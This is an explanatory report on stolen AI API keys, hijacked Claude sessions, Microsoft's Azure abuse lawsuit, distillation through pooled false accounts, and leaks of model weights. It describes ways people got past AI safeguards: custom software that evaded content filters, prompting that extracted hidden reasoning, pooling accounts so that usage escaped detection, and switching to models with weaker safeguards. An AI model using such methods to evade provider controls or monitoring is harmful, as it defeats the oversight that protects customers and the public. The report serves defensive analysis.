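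METR gives three reasons why it did not notice sooner. Its staff were used to very heavy use of AI models and to frequent error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. Its internal dashboard did not show all users when requests were hitting those limits. METR was not paying for the credits, so it did not receive a bill or run out of budget. It also had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

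Billing normally gives a key's owner a reason to watch for misuse, but METR lacked that reason because its credits were free. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, points out that the $600,000 is the commercial value of the credits and not a direct loss. The model's developer, which METR does not name, ran the models for the thief, probably at a cost below the list price.

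The theft ended when METR realised that no evaluation explained the increase in use. Staff traced it to the researcher's server, shut the server down, replaced the credentials and told the developer. METR does not mention any earlier warning from the developer, whose records would have shown the same increase. METR then tightened its rules on using its credentials on personal machines, introduced security reviews for applications that researchers put online, and added spending alerts to keys where it could.

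METR's post is unusually good evidence because METR had little to gain from describing its own mistakes, and its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings. METR showed the post to several AI companies before publication, but says their feedback led only to minor wording changes.

### A bill for a small company

Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that in February 2026 someone used a stolen Google Cloud key to run up $82,314.44 in charges at a small software company in Mexico in about two days. The company normally spent about $180 a month on AI, so the bill was equal to 38 years of ordinary use. In early March the developers said they had asked Google for relief but had not received any reduction.

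The thief spent an average of about $41,000 a day, compared with the company's usual $6. At that rate, an alert set at ten times normal daily spending would have gone off after about two minutes, if the usage figures were up to date.

The same kind of alert works less well for a heavy user. Suppose an organisation normally uses $50,000 worth of AI a day. A thief taking $28,600 a day, as in METR's case, would raise the total by 57%, but a large experiment could do the same. To tell them apart, the organisation would have to know which project each request belonged to, but METR's researchers had shared one general account.

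The Mexican case rests on the developers' own description in a small news outlet, so it is weaker evidence than METR's account. The outlet does not explain how the thief obtained the key.

### Stolen Claude sessions

In the last week of August 2026, Anthropic emailed subscribers to Claude, its AI assistant, to say that malware had stolen their login sessions. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, reported that the company had so far identified six such programs, five on Windows computers and one on a small number of Macs. The programs copy saved passwords and session tokens from infected computers, and Anthropic told subscribers that their Claude session was "likely one of the many things" collected.

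The stolen sessions let thieves consume paid usage without the owner's password, Ofonagoro reported in *Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions* (2026). The sessions also bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, because the owner had already passed that check.

According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, Anthropic said the sign of theft was a usage allowance that refilled and then drained without the owner opening Claude. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee therefore first loses the use of the service, and may come back to find that someone else has used up the allowance.

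The thief can also run up charges for the owner if the owner has turned on extra "usage credits". The security company Malwarebytes explains that paid plans can offer these credits, which let a subscriber keep using the service after reaching the plan's limit.

Anthropic responded by signing the affected users out, which made the stolen tokens useless. It also removed their saved payment cards and refunded charges it identified as unauthorised. Subscribers would presumably have borne the cost of any unauthorised charges it missed.

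Signing a user out leaves the malware on their computer, where it can copy the new session token if they log in again before removing it. Anthropic therefore told victims to remove the malware before changing their passwords and adding a payment card again. Removing the cards limited the damage for people who did these steps in the wrong order, since a thief with a new token would have no card to charge.

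Anthropic blamed an unnamed "bad actor" and said it had no reason to believe the malware had anything to do with Claude. This fits the account of one victim, who posted Anthropic's email on Reddit and traced the infection to a pirated game from a Russian underground forum. Other victims may have been infected in other ways, and Malwarebytes said it was unknown whether the criminals were targeting people likely to use Claude for work.

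It is also unclear how long the thieves had been using the sessions, and whether they used Claude themselves or sold the access. The owner sees a drained allowance in either case. Anthropic could learn more from its logs. Requests on many unrelated subjects, in several languages and at all hours, would suggest that a relay was serving many customers through one account.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that people were using its customers' API keys to produce illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The people misusing the keys had collected them from public websites. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its cloud platform.

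That December, about five months after the misuse was discovered, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, although it could cancel individual stolen keys without waiting for a court. The legal news service Law360 reported on 10 January 2025 that the judge had let the company seize a website. Microsoft considered the website instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

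Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into three groups. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted and supplied it to customers, often at several price levels, and users generated images. Many were sexual images of celebrities, made without their consent.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images. It also describes three users, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who gained access but do not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Some people may therefore have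 wanted only to use the models without paying.

Microsoft offered the Azure OpenAI Service only to customers who met its eligibility criteria. A thief with a stolen key could rely on the check that the real customer had passed, as well as shift the cost to someone else. Other safeguards examined the user's request and the model's output, and Microsoft alleges that the defendants used custom software to get around them. Microsoft also monitored customers' usage for signs of abuse, but its announcement does not give a starting date for the misuse, so it is hard to judge how quickly that monitoring worked.

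Microsoft sued under four federal laws, which cover computer fraud, the circumvention of copyright protection, trademarks and racketeering, and made two claims under Virginia law. To establish the Virginia court's jurisdiction over people who lived abroad, it argued that they had used web addresses ending in ".org" and ".net", which organisations in Reston, Virginia, administer, and had copied images to an Amazon computer in the state. Because those organisations are within the court's jurisdiction, they can also help to take over a web address even when its owner is overseas.

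The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. To win such an injunction in federal court, a company must show that it is likely to succeed, but the facts in the complaint remain allegations. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and other countries. It is unclear whether the suit ended in a judgment or whether any referrals led to charges.

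The seizure disturbed the network. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame other members. Microsoft presents these reactions as evidence of a powerful deterrent, but members who reacted this way may still have kept using stolen keys.

Microsoft's announcement does not say how much the misuse cost or who paid. Its customer agreement forbids customers to rent or lend access and makes them responsible for their end users' violations. These terms plainly cover a customer who resells access, but it is less clear that a thief counts as an end user, and the complaint presents the customers as victims. One of the emails to the lawyers described a relay with more than 3,500 users and a possible theft of millions of dollars from Azure, but its sender was accusing others and the figures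 are unconfirmed.

### Stolen keys in a criminal hacking tool

In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Bitsight reported that a seller on a restricted criminal forum was marketing an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the owner of the key pays for attacks on other people's systems.

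The owner of a stolen key may also come under suspicion, because an investigator who traced an attack through the AI provider's logs would first reach the organisation that lost the key.

Bitsight found an advertisement, not a documented theft, and its report does not identify a key's owner, how long any misuse lasted or any loss. The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but the numbers come from the seller's own dashboard and Bitsight could not verify them. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate. That is reasonable, since an attacker may need only one real weakness to break into a system, but it assumes that some of the findings are real.

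The company also analysed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents and two related technical subjects rose by 67%. This figure measures discussion on the forums, and one popular advertisement can produce many posts without many sales. Bitsight predicts that thieves will sell keys purely to run tools like this one.

Cancelling stolen keys would not stop all such attacks, because criminals can run models with published weights on rented servers without an account at any AI provider. Mentions of these models also rose sharply on the forums.

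### Restricted models and approved contractors

Developers give some outside organisations, including METR, access to models that the public cannot use. METR treats keys to public models as less sensitive than keys to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, or the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. The key stolen in March was for public models, and the researcher who lost it had no access to the more sensitive keys, which limited the damage.

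In early May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They tested its public systems for weaknesses, tried to log in to its accounts and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated.

During the same period, METR had accidentally put some sensitive model outputs in a database that outsiders could reach through a flaw in one of its public services. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had briefly probed the same service, but METR's investigation found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen any private data. METR says only that they may have wanted access to models.

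A more direct case involves Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic had released only to a limited group for testing. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum was using the model without permission. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, using the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

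Besides using the contractor's access, the group guessed where to find the model from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to Fortune (2026). The group seems to have used the credentials to get into the contractor's systems and the guess to find Mythos from there.

The group had been using the model regularly and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* dates Anthropic's investigation to two weeks after the model's announcement, so the access had lasted about that long. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

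Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm the access itself, but a live demonstration is fairly strong evidence that the group could reach the model. The claim that the group's members did nothing harmful has much weaker support, because it comes from a person familiar with the group. It is unclear when the access ended.

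Monitoring usage volume would have been a poor defence here. A handful of people asking ordinary questions use far less than METR's thief did, and an evaluation contractor has good reasons to send unusual requests at irregular hours. Anthropic would have had to recognise that some users were not the people it had approved.

### How the cases came to light

The first warning was different in nearly every case, and in some it is unclear whether the provider or the customer saw it first.

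| Case | Legitimate holder | Known length of misuse | First known sign | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's key | METR | Three weeks | Heavy use that belonged to no evaluation | The developer that had given METR free credits |
| Google Cloud key | A small company in Mexico | About two days | Not reported | The company, as of March 2026 |
| Claude sessions | Individual subscribers | Unknown | Allowances that drained while owners were away | Subscribers, and Anthropic where it gave refunds |
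| Azure OpenAI keys | Microsoft's customers | Unknown | Illicit content | Not public |
| Mythos Preview | A contractor's employee | About two weeks when reported | Bloomberg's report, as far as is publicly known | Not public |

The public also learned of the cases in different ways. METR chose to publish an account, while Microsoft went to court. Anthropic privately emailed the owners of the stolen sessions, and some of them posted the email online. When Notebookcheck covered the story, Anthropic had made no public statement and its status page did not mention the thefts. The case might have remained private if no recipient had shared the email.

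A short list of public cases could reflect few thefts or many. Ten reports in a year would mean ten thefts if victims made every theft public, but a thousand if only one theft in a hundred became public.

Published cases also overrepresent thefts that someone noticed. A thief who took $500 of credits a day from an account as busy as METR's might never be noticed, yet would take $182,500 in a year. For the same reason, the three weeks in METR's case and the two days in Mexico are weak evidence of how long a typical theft lasts.

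Providers already have some of the missing numbers. Anthropic knows how many subscribers it signed out in August 2026 and how many it had in total. Dividing the first number by the second would give a minimum rate of session theft among its customers, since Anthropic could count only the thefts it had detected.

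## What AI developers report about pooled accounts and their defences

A relay can open its own accounts instead of using stolen keys. Such an account may be valid and paid for, but it is under a false name or its user is in a country where the provider does not offer its service. No honest customer gets an unexpected bill, so nobody outside the provider has a reason to notice.

The loss is also different. The thief who took METR's key used computing time at someone else's expense. A rival developer with a false account may pay for its computing time, but it can keep the model's answers even after the account is closed and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation.

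Whether an account needs a false identity depends on the provider's rules. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had confirmed that they served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). This was legal because American export controls did not cover Singapore. Anthropic refuses subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are, so an Alibaba office in Singapore could be an ordinary customer of OpenAI but would have to hide its ownership to use Claude.

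### Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each.

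Anthropic said the three companies reached Claude through commercial relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

Anthropic identified the companies by comparing network addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Many honest customers switch quickly to a new model, so this is weaker evidence than the links to named employees. None of the three companies had replied publicly or to reporters when TechInformed covered the accusations.

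In June Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. According to 台灣產經新聞網, Anthropic said people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 false accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave a much higher total. It described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them.

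| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them together would count some exchanges twice. If both are complete, Alibaba's use of Claude more than tripled, from an average of 640,000 exchanges a day in the period Anthropic complained about in its letter to at least 2.2 million a day from then until the end of July. But the September figure may include earlier traffic that Anthropic had missed in June. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported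 that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

These counts are not counts of training examples. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite substitution, with relays apparently replacing expensive models with cheaper ones.

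### How pooling hides heavy use

Pooled accounts are many accounts used together so that losing one does not interrupt service. Spreading requests across them also makes each account look less unusual. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account, which a small software company could easily send.

Moonshot's use was even harder to detect. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded customer requests in ten days and a network of 5,380 accounts. If Moonshot spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, fewer than many individual subscribers send.

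Traffic can also continue after a developer bans a pool. Alibaba had two main pools, the first with nearly 5,000 accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so these companies seem to have been customers of the same relays.

The distinction between false accounts and stolen keys is less clear in practice. Anthropic says the relays use both and pay for some accounts with stolen cards. It gives no breakdown, so its figures do not show what share of the traffic depended on theft.

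A developer can also obtain Claude's answers without opening an account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. This is better evidence that some relays store prompts than SOCRadar's general statement, but it does not show how many do.

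### Reports from OpenAI, Google and US agencies

OpenAI made similar accusations before Anthropic did. In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. In a passage quoted by The News, the memo said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees were used to reach OpenAI's models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. Just Security treats the memo as corroboration of Anthropic's account. It does offer some support, because the two companies have separate logs and described the same behaviour, but both compete with DeepSeek.

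In September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The attempt began in early July. OpenAI said the operators had manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, and had not broken its encryption or got into a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign but offered no hard evidence.

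The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives a broader description, attributing attempts to copy Google's Gemini models to private companies and researchers around the world. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It described the general method as using "legitimate" access, since the person sending the prompts does not have to break in.

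The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes pooling by hackers. One group pooled accounts at several AI providers. Google linked the group to China and said it had targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. Pooling therefore also serves people who want to hide who they are while using a model for hacking.

The US government has made the strongest claims. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also said that some of the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which is pooling with paid accounts.

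The advisory contains at least one error in its dates. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, after that period and eight months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then the period is wrong. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for the history of a particular model, though it does not show that DeepSeek is innocent.

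### Interests and denials

Developers decide which campaigns to disclose, and outsiders cannot check their counts without the logs. Developers also gain from the accusations. Anthropic argued in its February post for export controls on advanced chips, saying that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. OpenAI called on Congress to legislate when it published its defences in November, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Both companies would benefit commercially if customers or governments turned away from cheaper Chinese models.

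Those interests give more reason to doubt the claims about what distillation achieved than to doubt that the accounts existed. Anthropic named companies and gave dates and numbers that those companies could try to rebut. It also admitted that its bans had failed to stop Alibaba, which reflects poorly on its security.

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In July the Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that they lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It repeated in September that distillation was a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*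 reported that the foreign ministry called the advisory unfounded. These general denials do not address the specific accounts. If American companies do distil Chinese models, that would support the charge of hypocrisy but would not show that Anthropic's counts are wrong.

### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a strong "teacher" model. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The student learns only from the text it is given and never receives the teacher's weights, so how much it gains depends on the questions and on how capable it already was.

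The teacher's reasoning is especially useful because it shows how to reach an answer. 新智元 reported that OpenAI tested this by training one copy of a student model on the teacher's full reasoning and another on the summaries and final answers that users can see. The copy trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. The result supports hiding the reasoning, but it does not show how much either form of distillation adds to a model trained without distillation.

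Distillation can also use a model's judgements directly, instead of imitating its answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. For this purpose, a short reply containing a score may be as useful as a long essay.

Distillation does not transfer a model's safeguards along with its abilities. Some safeguards are separate programs that block requests on the provider's servers, so they are not part of the answers used to train the student model. A developer collecting useful answers also has little reason to keep the refusals. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the saved exchanges contained little about those subjects, but it published no scores with this claim. The company that trains the student can add its own safeguards.

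There are good reasons to doubt that distillation explains most of Chinese AI's progress. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in the wider Chinese industry. The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company may collect a lot of data that barely improves its models. The Commerce Ministry argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that some already lead the world.

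The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how much they could contribute to training a model. If an average exchange yields 2,000 tokens of usable text, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February come to 300 million tokens, while the initial training of a large model uses trillions. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would come to about 300 billion tokens, which is substantial, but only if all of them were usable.

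However, developers mostly use distilled text in a later stage of training, which needs far less data and strongly affects how well a model reasons and writes code. This stage is also quick enough to weaken the ministry's argument about timing. Most likely, distillation saves these companies time and money on particular skills, and the rest of their models' ability comes from their own work. A firmer estimate would require training the same model with and without the distilled text, and only the accused companies could do this for Qwen or Kimi.

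The boundary between proper and improper distillation is also disputed. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and MEXC's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Firms DeepSeek, Moonshot, and MiniMax* reports that analysts told CNBC the line can be blurry. The false identities and stolen cards that Anthropic describes are easier to condemn than the training method.

### Defences against stolen keys

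Short-lived credentials expire after a set time, and the customer's program then has to obtain new ones. If a credential lasts an hour and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 30 minutes on average. At the rate of METR's theft, the loss would be about $600 instead of $600,000. But METR's attacker had kept a way back into the server and could have copied each new credential as it arrived. Honest customers also have to build renewal into their software, and their service stops if renewal fails.

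A spending limit caps the loss from a stolen key however long the theft lasts. The Mexican company that normally spent $180 a month would have lost 99% less with a firm limit of $1,000. A limit also hurts customers whose own use rises suddenly, because their product stops working when it is most popular. Some keys, including the one METR lost, cannot have a limit.

Companies can also search public code and apps for exposed keys and cancel them. Criminals run the same searches, and Anthropic describes one who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and checked them for passwords and keys left in the code. In Unit 42's cases, attackers connected exposed credentials to a relay within minutes, so a daily search would often come too late. Automatic cancellation protects the key's owner from charges but can break a working product without warning.

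None of these measures does much against a false account, because any new credentials go to whoever opened it, the operator expects the bill, and the key was never exposed. A spending or usage limit does make a pool more expensive to run, though. With a limit of 500 requests a day per account, Alibaba would have needed about 6,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500. Anthropic's two reports on distillation give no results for any of the three defences, which address a different problem.

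### Defences against false accounts

Identity checks address false names and hidden locations. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. By September it could also require users to prove their identity when it saw signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it banned those who failed. An honest student or researcher may have to wait, hand over an identity document, or lose access because they don't have an acceptable one. Anthropic has not said how many people it checked or how many honest users failed.

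In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users also kept reaching Claude through partner services that do not store customers' messages. Anthropic concluded that safe access to its models for advanced biology requires keeping some data. That would be a real drawback for honest laboratories with confidential research, which have good reasons to want no record.

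Providers look for pools by checking for accounts with shared payment methods, similar prompts or coordinated timing. Anthropic tries to attribute a whole group to one organisation before acting, so that it can ban the accounts together. OpenAI bans coordinated groups in the same way and removes thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a marked rise in the summer of 2026, according to 新智元. These figures measure effort rather than how many accounts remained, and bans may rise either because detection has improved or because pools are opening more accounts.

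The harm to honest users depends on how often a detector flags them by mistake. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to pools. A detector that finds 90% of the pooled accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would flag 18,000 pooled accounts and 9,980 honest ones. If the provider banned every flagged account, more than a third of the bans would be mistakes.

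Sharing warnings helps when a pool spreads its requests over several providers, because each provider sees only some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft, and Anthropic also sends technical details to cloud companies and governments. The February attributions are the nearest thing to a published result of this sharing, since reports from other companies supported some of them.

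Zhipu's behaviour is a good argument for AI companies to share warnings about suspicious customers. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Stronger protection at one company had moved part of the problem to another. But if companies share warnings, honest customers could lose their accounts with several providers at once because of a single mistake.

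### Restricting what the model reveals

Providers can also make their models' answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also prevented new API accounts from editing the conversation before the reasoning. Google has defences that can worsen the performance of a student model, which is trained on another model's answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers.

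Each of these defences has a drawback for honest users. Summaries make it harder to check how a model reached its answer, and some programs have legitimate reasons to edit earlier messages. Altered answers are the most troubling, because a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would receive worse answers without knowing it.

This defence has the clearest published result. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* appeared on 20 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded an average of 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran the tests internally, with six AI models as the attackers.

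A 270-fold reduction is large even if the tests were easier than real attacks. Still, if 0.2% of requests succeeded in a campaign as big as Alibaba's at its peak, the operator would collect about 6,000 pieces of reasoning a day. Anthropic also watched one lab send more than 12,000 test requests, nearly all of which failed, and then build a larger campaign on the few methods that had worked. Because real operators learn from their successes in this way, the success rate of the best attack measures the protection better than the average does.

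## Documented leaks of model weights

Someone who copies a model's weights needs the provider's servers only once, while relays and distillers need them for every answer they collect. Two leaks of weights are well documented, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. Both models are long out of date. In both cases the files seem to have leaked through someone who had permission to hold them rather than through a break-in.

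### Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Applicants had to accept a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Meta reviewed each application individually and gave successful applicants the full weights. The largest model had 65 billion parameters. LLaMA outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests.

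A week later, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent download. BitTorrent users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central copy for a company to remove. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public.

Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, told The Verge that the leaker had accidentally included the personal download link Meta had sent them. The link still worked and delivered the files from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. The four models have 118 billion parameters in total, or about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so downloading them all at that speed would take about 18 minutes.

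Presser publicised the link. Meta disabled it within two hours, but this did not affect the copies people already had. About 90 minutes after starting work on a replacement, Presser had a complete copy online elsewhere, and assumed that thousands of people then downloaded it.

Meta also sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted a request in which Meta called a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". That copy went offline, but several torrents remained easy to find. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, still described the model's availability as "unrestrained" in a letter to Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023).

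Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by comparing the link with its list of recipients, but Meta does not appear to have named anyone publicly. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its way of sharing models, and Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

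The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. The number matters because a single dishonest recipient can leak the weights. If a company approves 1,000 people and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. With five recipients, it is about 2.5%. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API, which would have kept the weights on its own servers.

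They put "leak" in quotation marks, argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, and pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. That is a fair reason not to treat LLaMA as a test of how well a company can protect weights it is determined to keep private. The case is better evidence of how little a developer can do after a leak.

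Experts disagreed about the danger. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one, because using a language model for crime takes talent and time that most criminals lack. By June, the senators could document only minor misuse, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. They worried mainly about future fraud and other crime.

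### Mistral's early-access model

In 2023 Mistral retrained Llama 2 to make a model for a few selected customers. Around 28 January 2024 an anonymous user posted a version of it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the name "miqu-1-70b". VentureBeat reported that a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Hugging Face post said that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and users soon guessed that it came from Mistral.

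Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model. Mistral had shared it much more narrowly than Meta had shared LLaMA, but even a few customers can have many employees, and any employee with access to the files can copy them.

The leaked version was quantised, meaning its weights were stored at lower precision so that it could run on cheaper hardware. It also carried a watermark, but Mensch did not explain what the watermark contained or whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer. Another user soon posted an unquantised version. Such conversions alter the stored weights, so a watermark can help trace a leak only if it survives them.

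Mensch commented on the page that the poster "might consider attribution", but Mistral did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the files. They were still there when VentureBeat published its article.

His relaxed response was reasonable if the model was, as he said, an old one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". But The Decoder reported that in most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, and that in some it also beat Mistral Medium, a stronger model that the company had kept closed. The leak therefore released a model that performed about as well as one Mistral was still selling.

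### Court cases in 2026

No one appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. Two engineers from leading AI companies faced criminal cases in American courts in 2026, but neither case is known to involve stolen weights.

On 9 October 2026, an FBI investigation of a recording device hidden at OpenAI led to the arrest of one of the company's engineers. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that OpenAI found the device behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. The company allegedly found a second in an unattended bag five days later. OpenAI used the conference room for confidential technical and strategic meetings, and according to the complaint, the engineer was not authorized to enter it.

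Prosecutors accused him of using a device to eavesdrop on conversations, or trying to, an offence with a maximum sentence of five years. No plea had been reported by mid-October, and he is presumed innocent. A counterintelligence section of the Justice Department assisted with the case, but prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government directed him.

OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. A microphone in a conference room could not have copied model weights, but it could have picked up information useful to someone planning to steal them. The device's contents were encrypted when OpenAI found it, and prosecutors have not said what it recorded.

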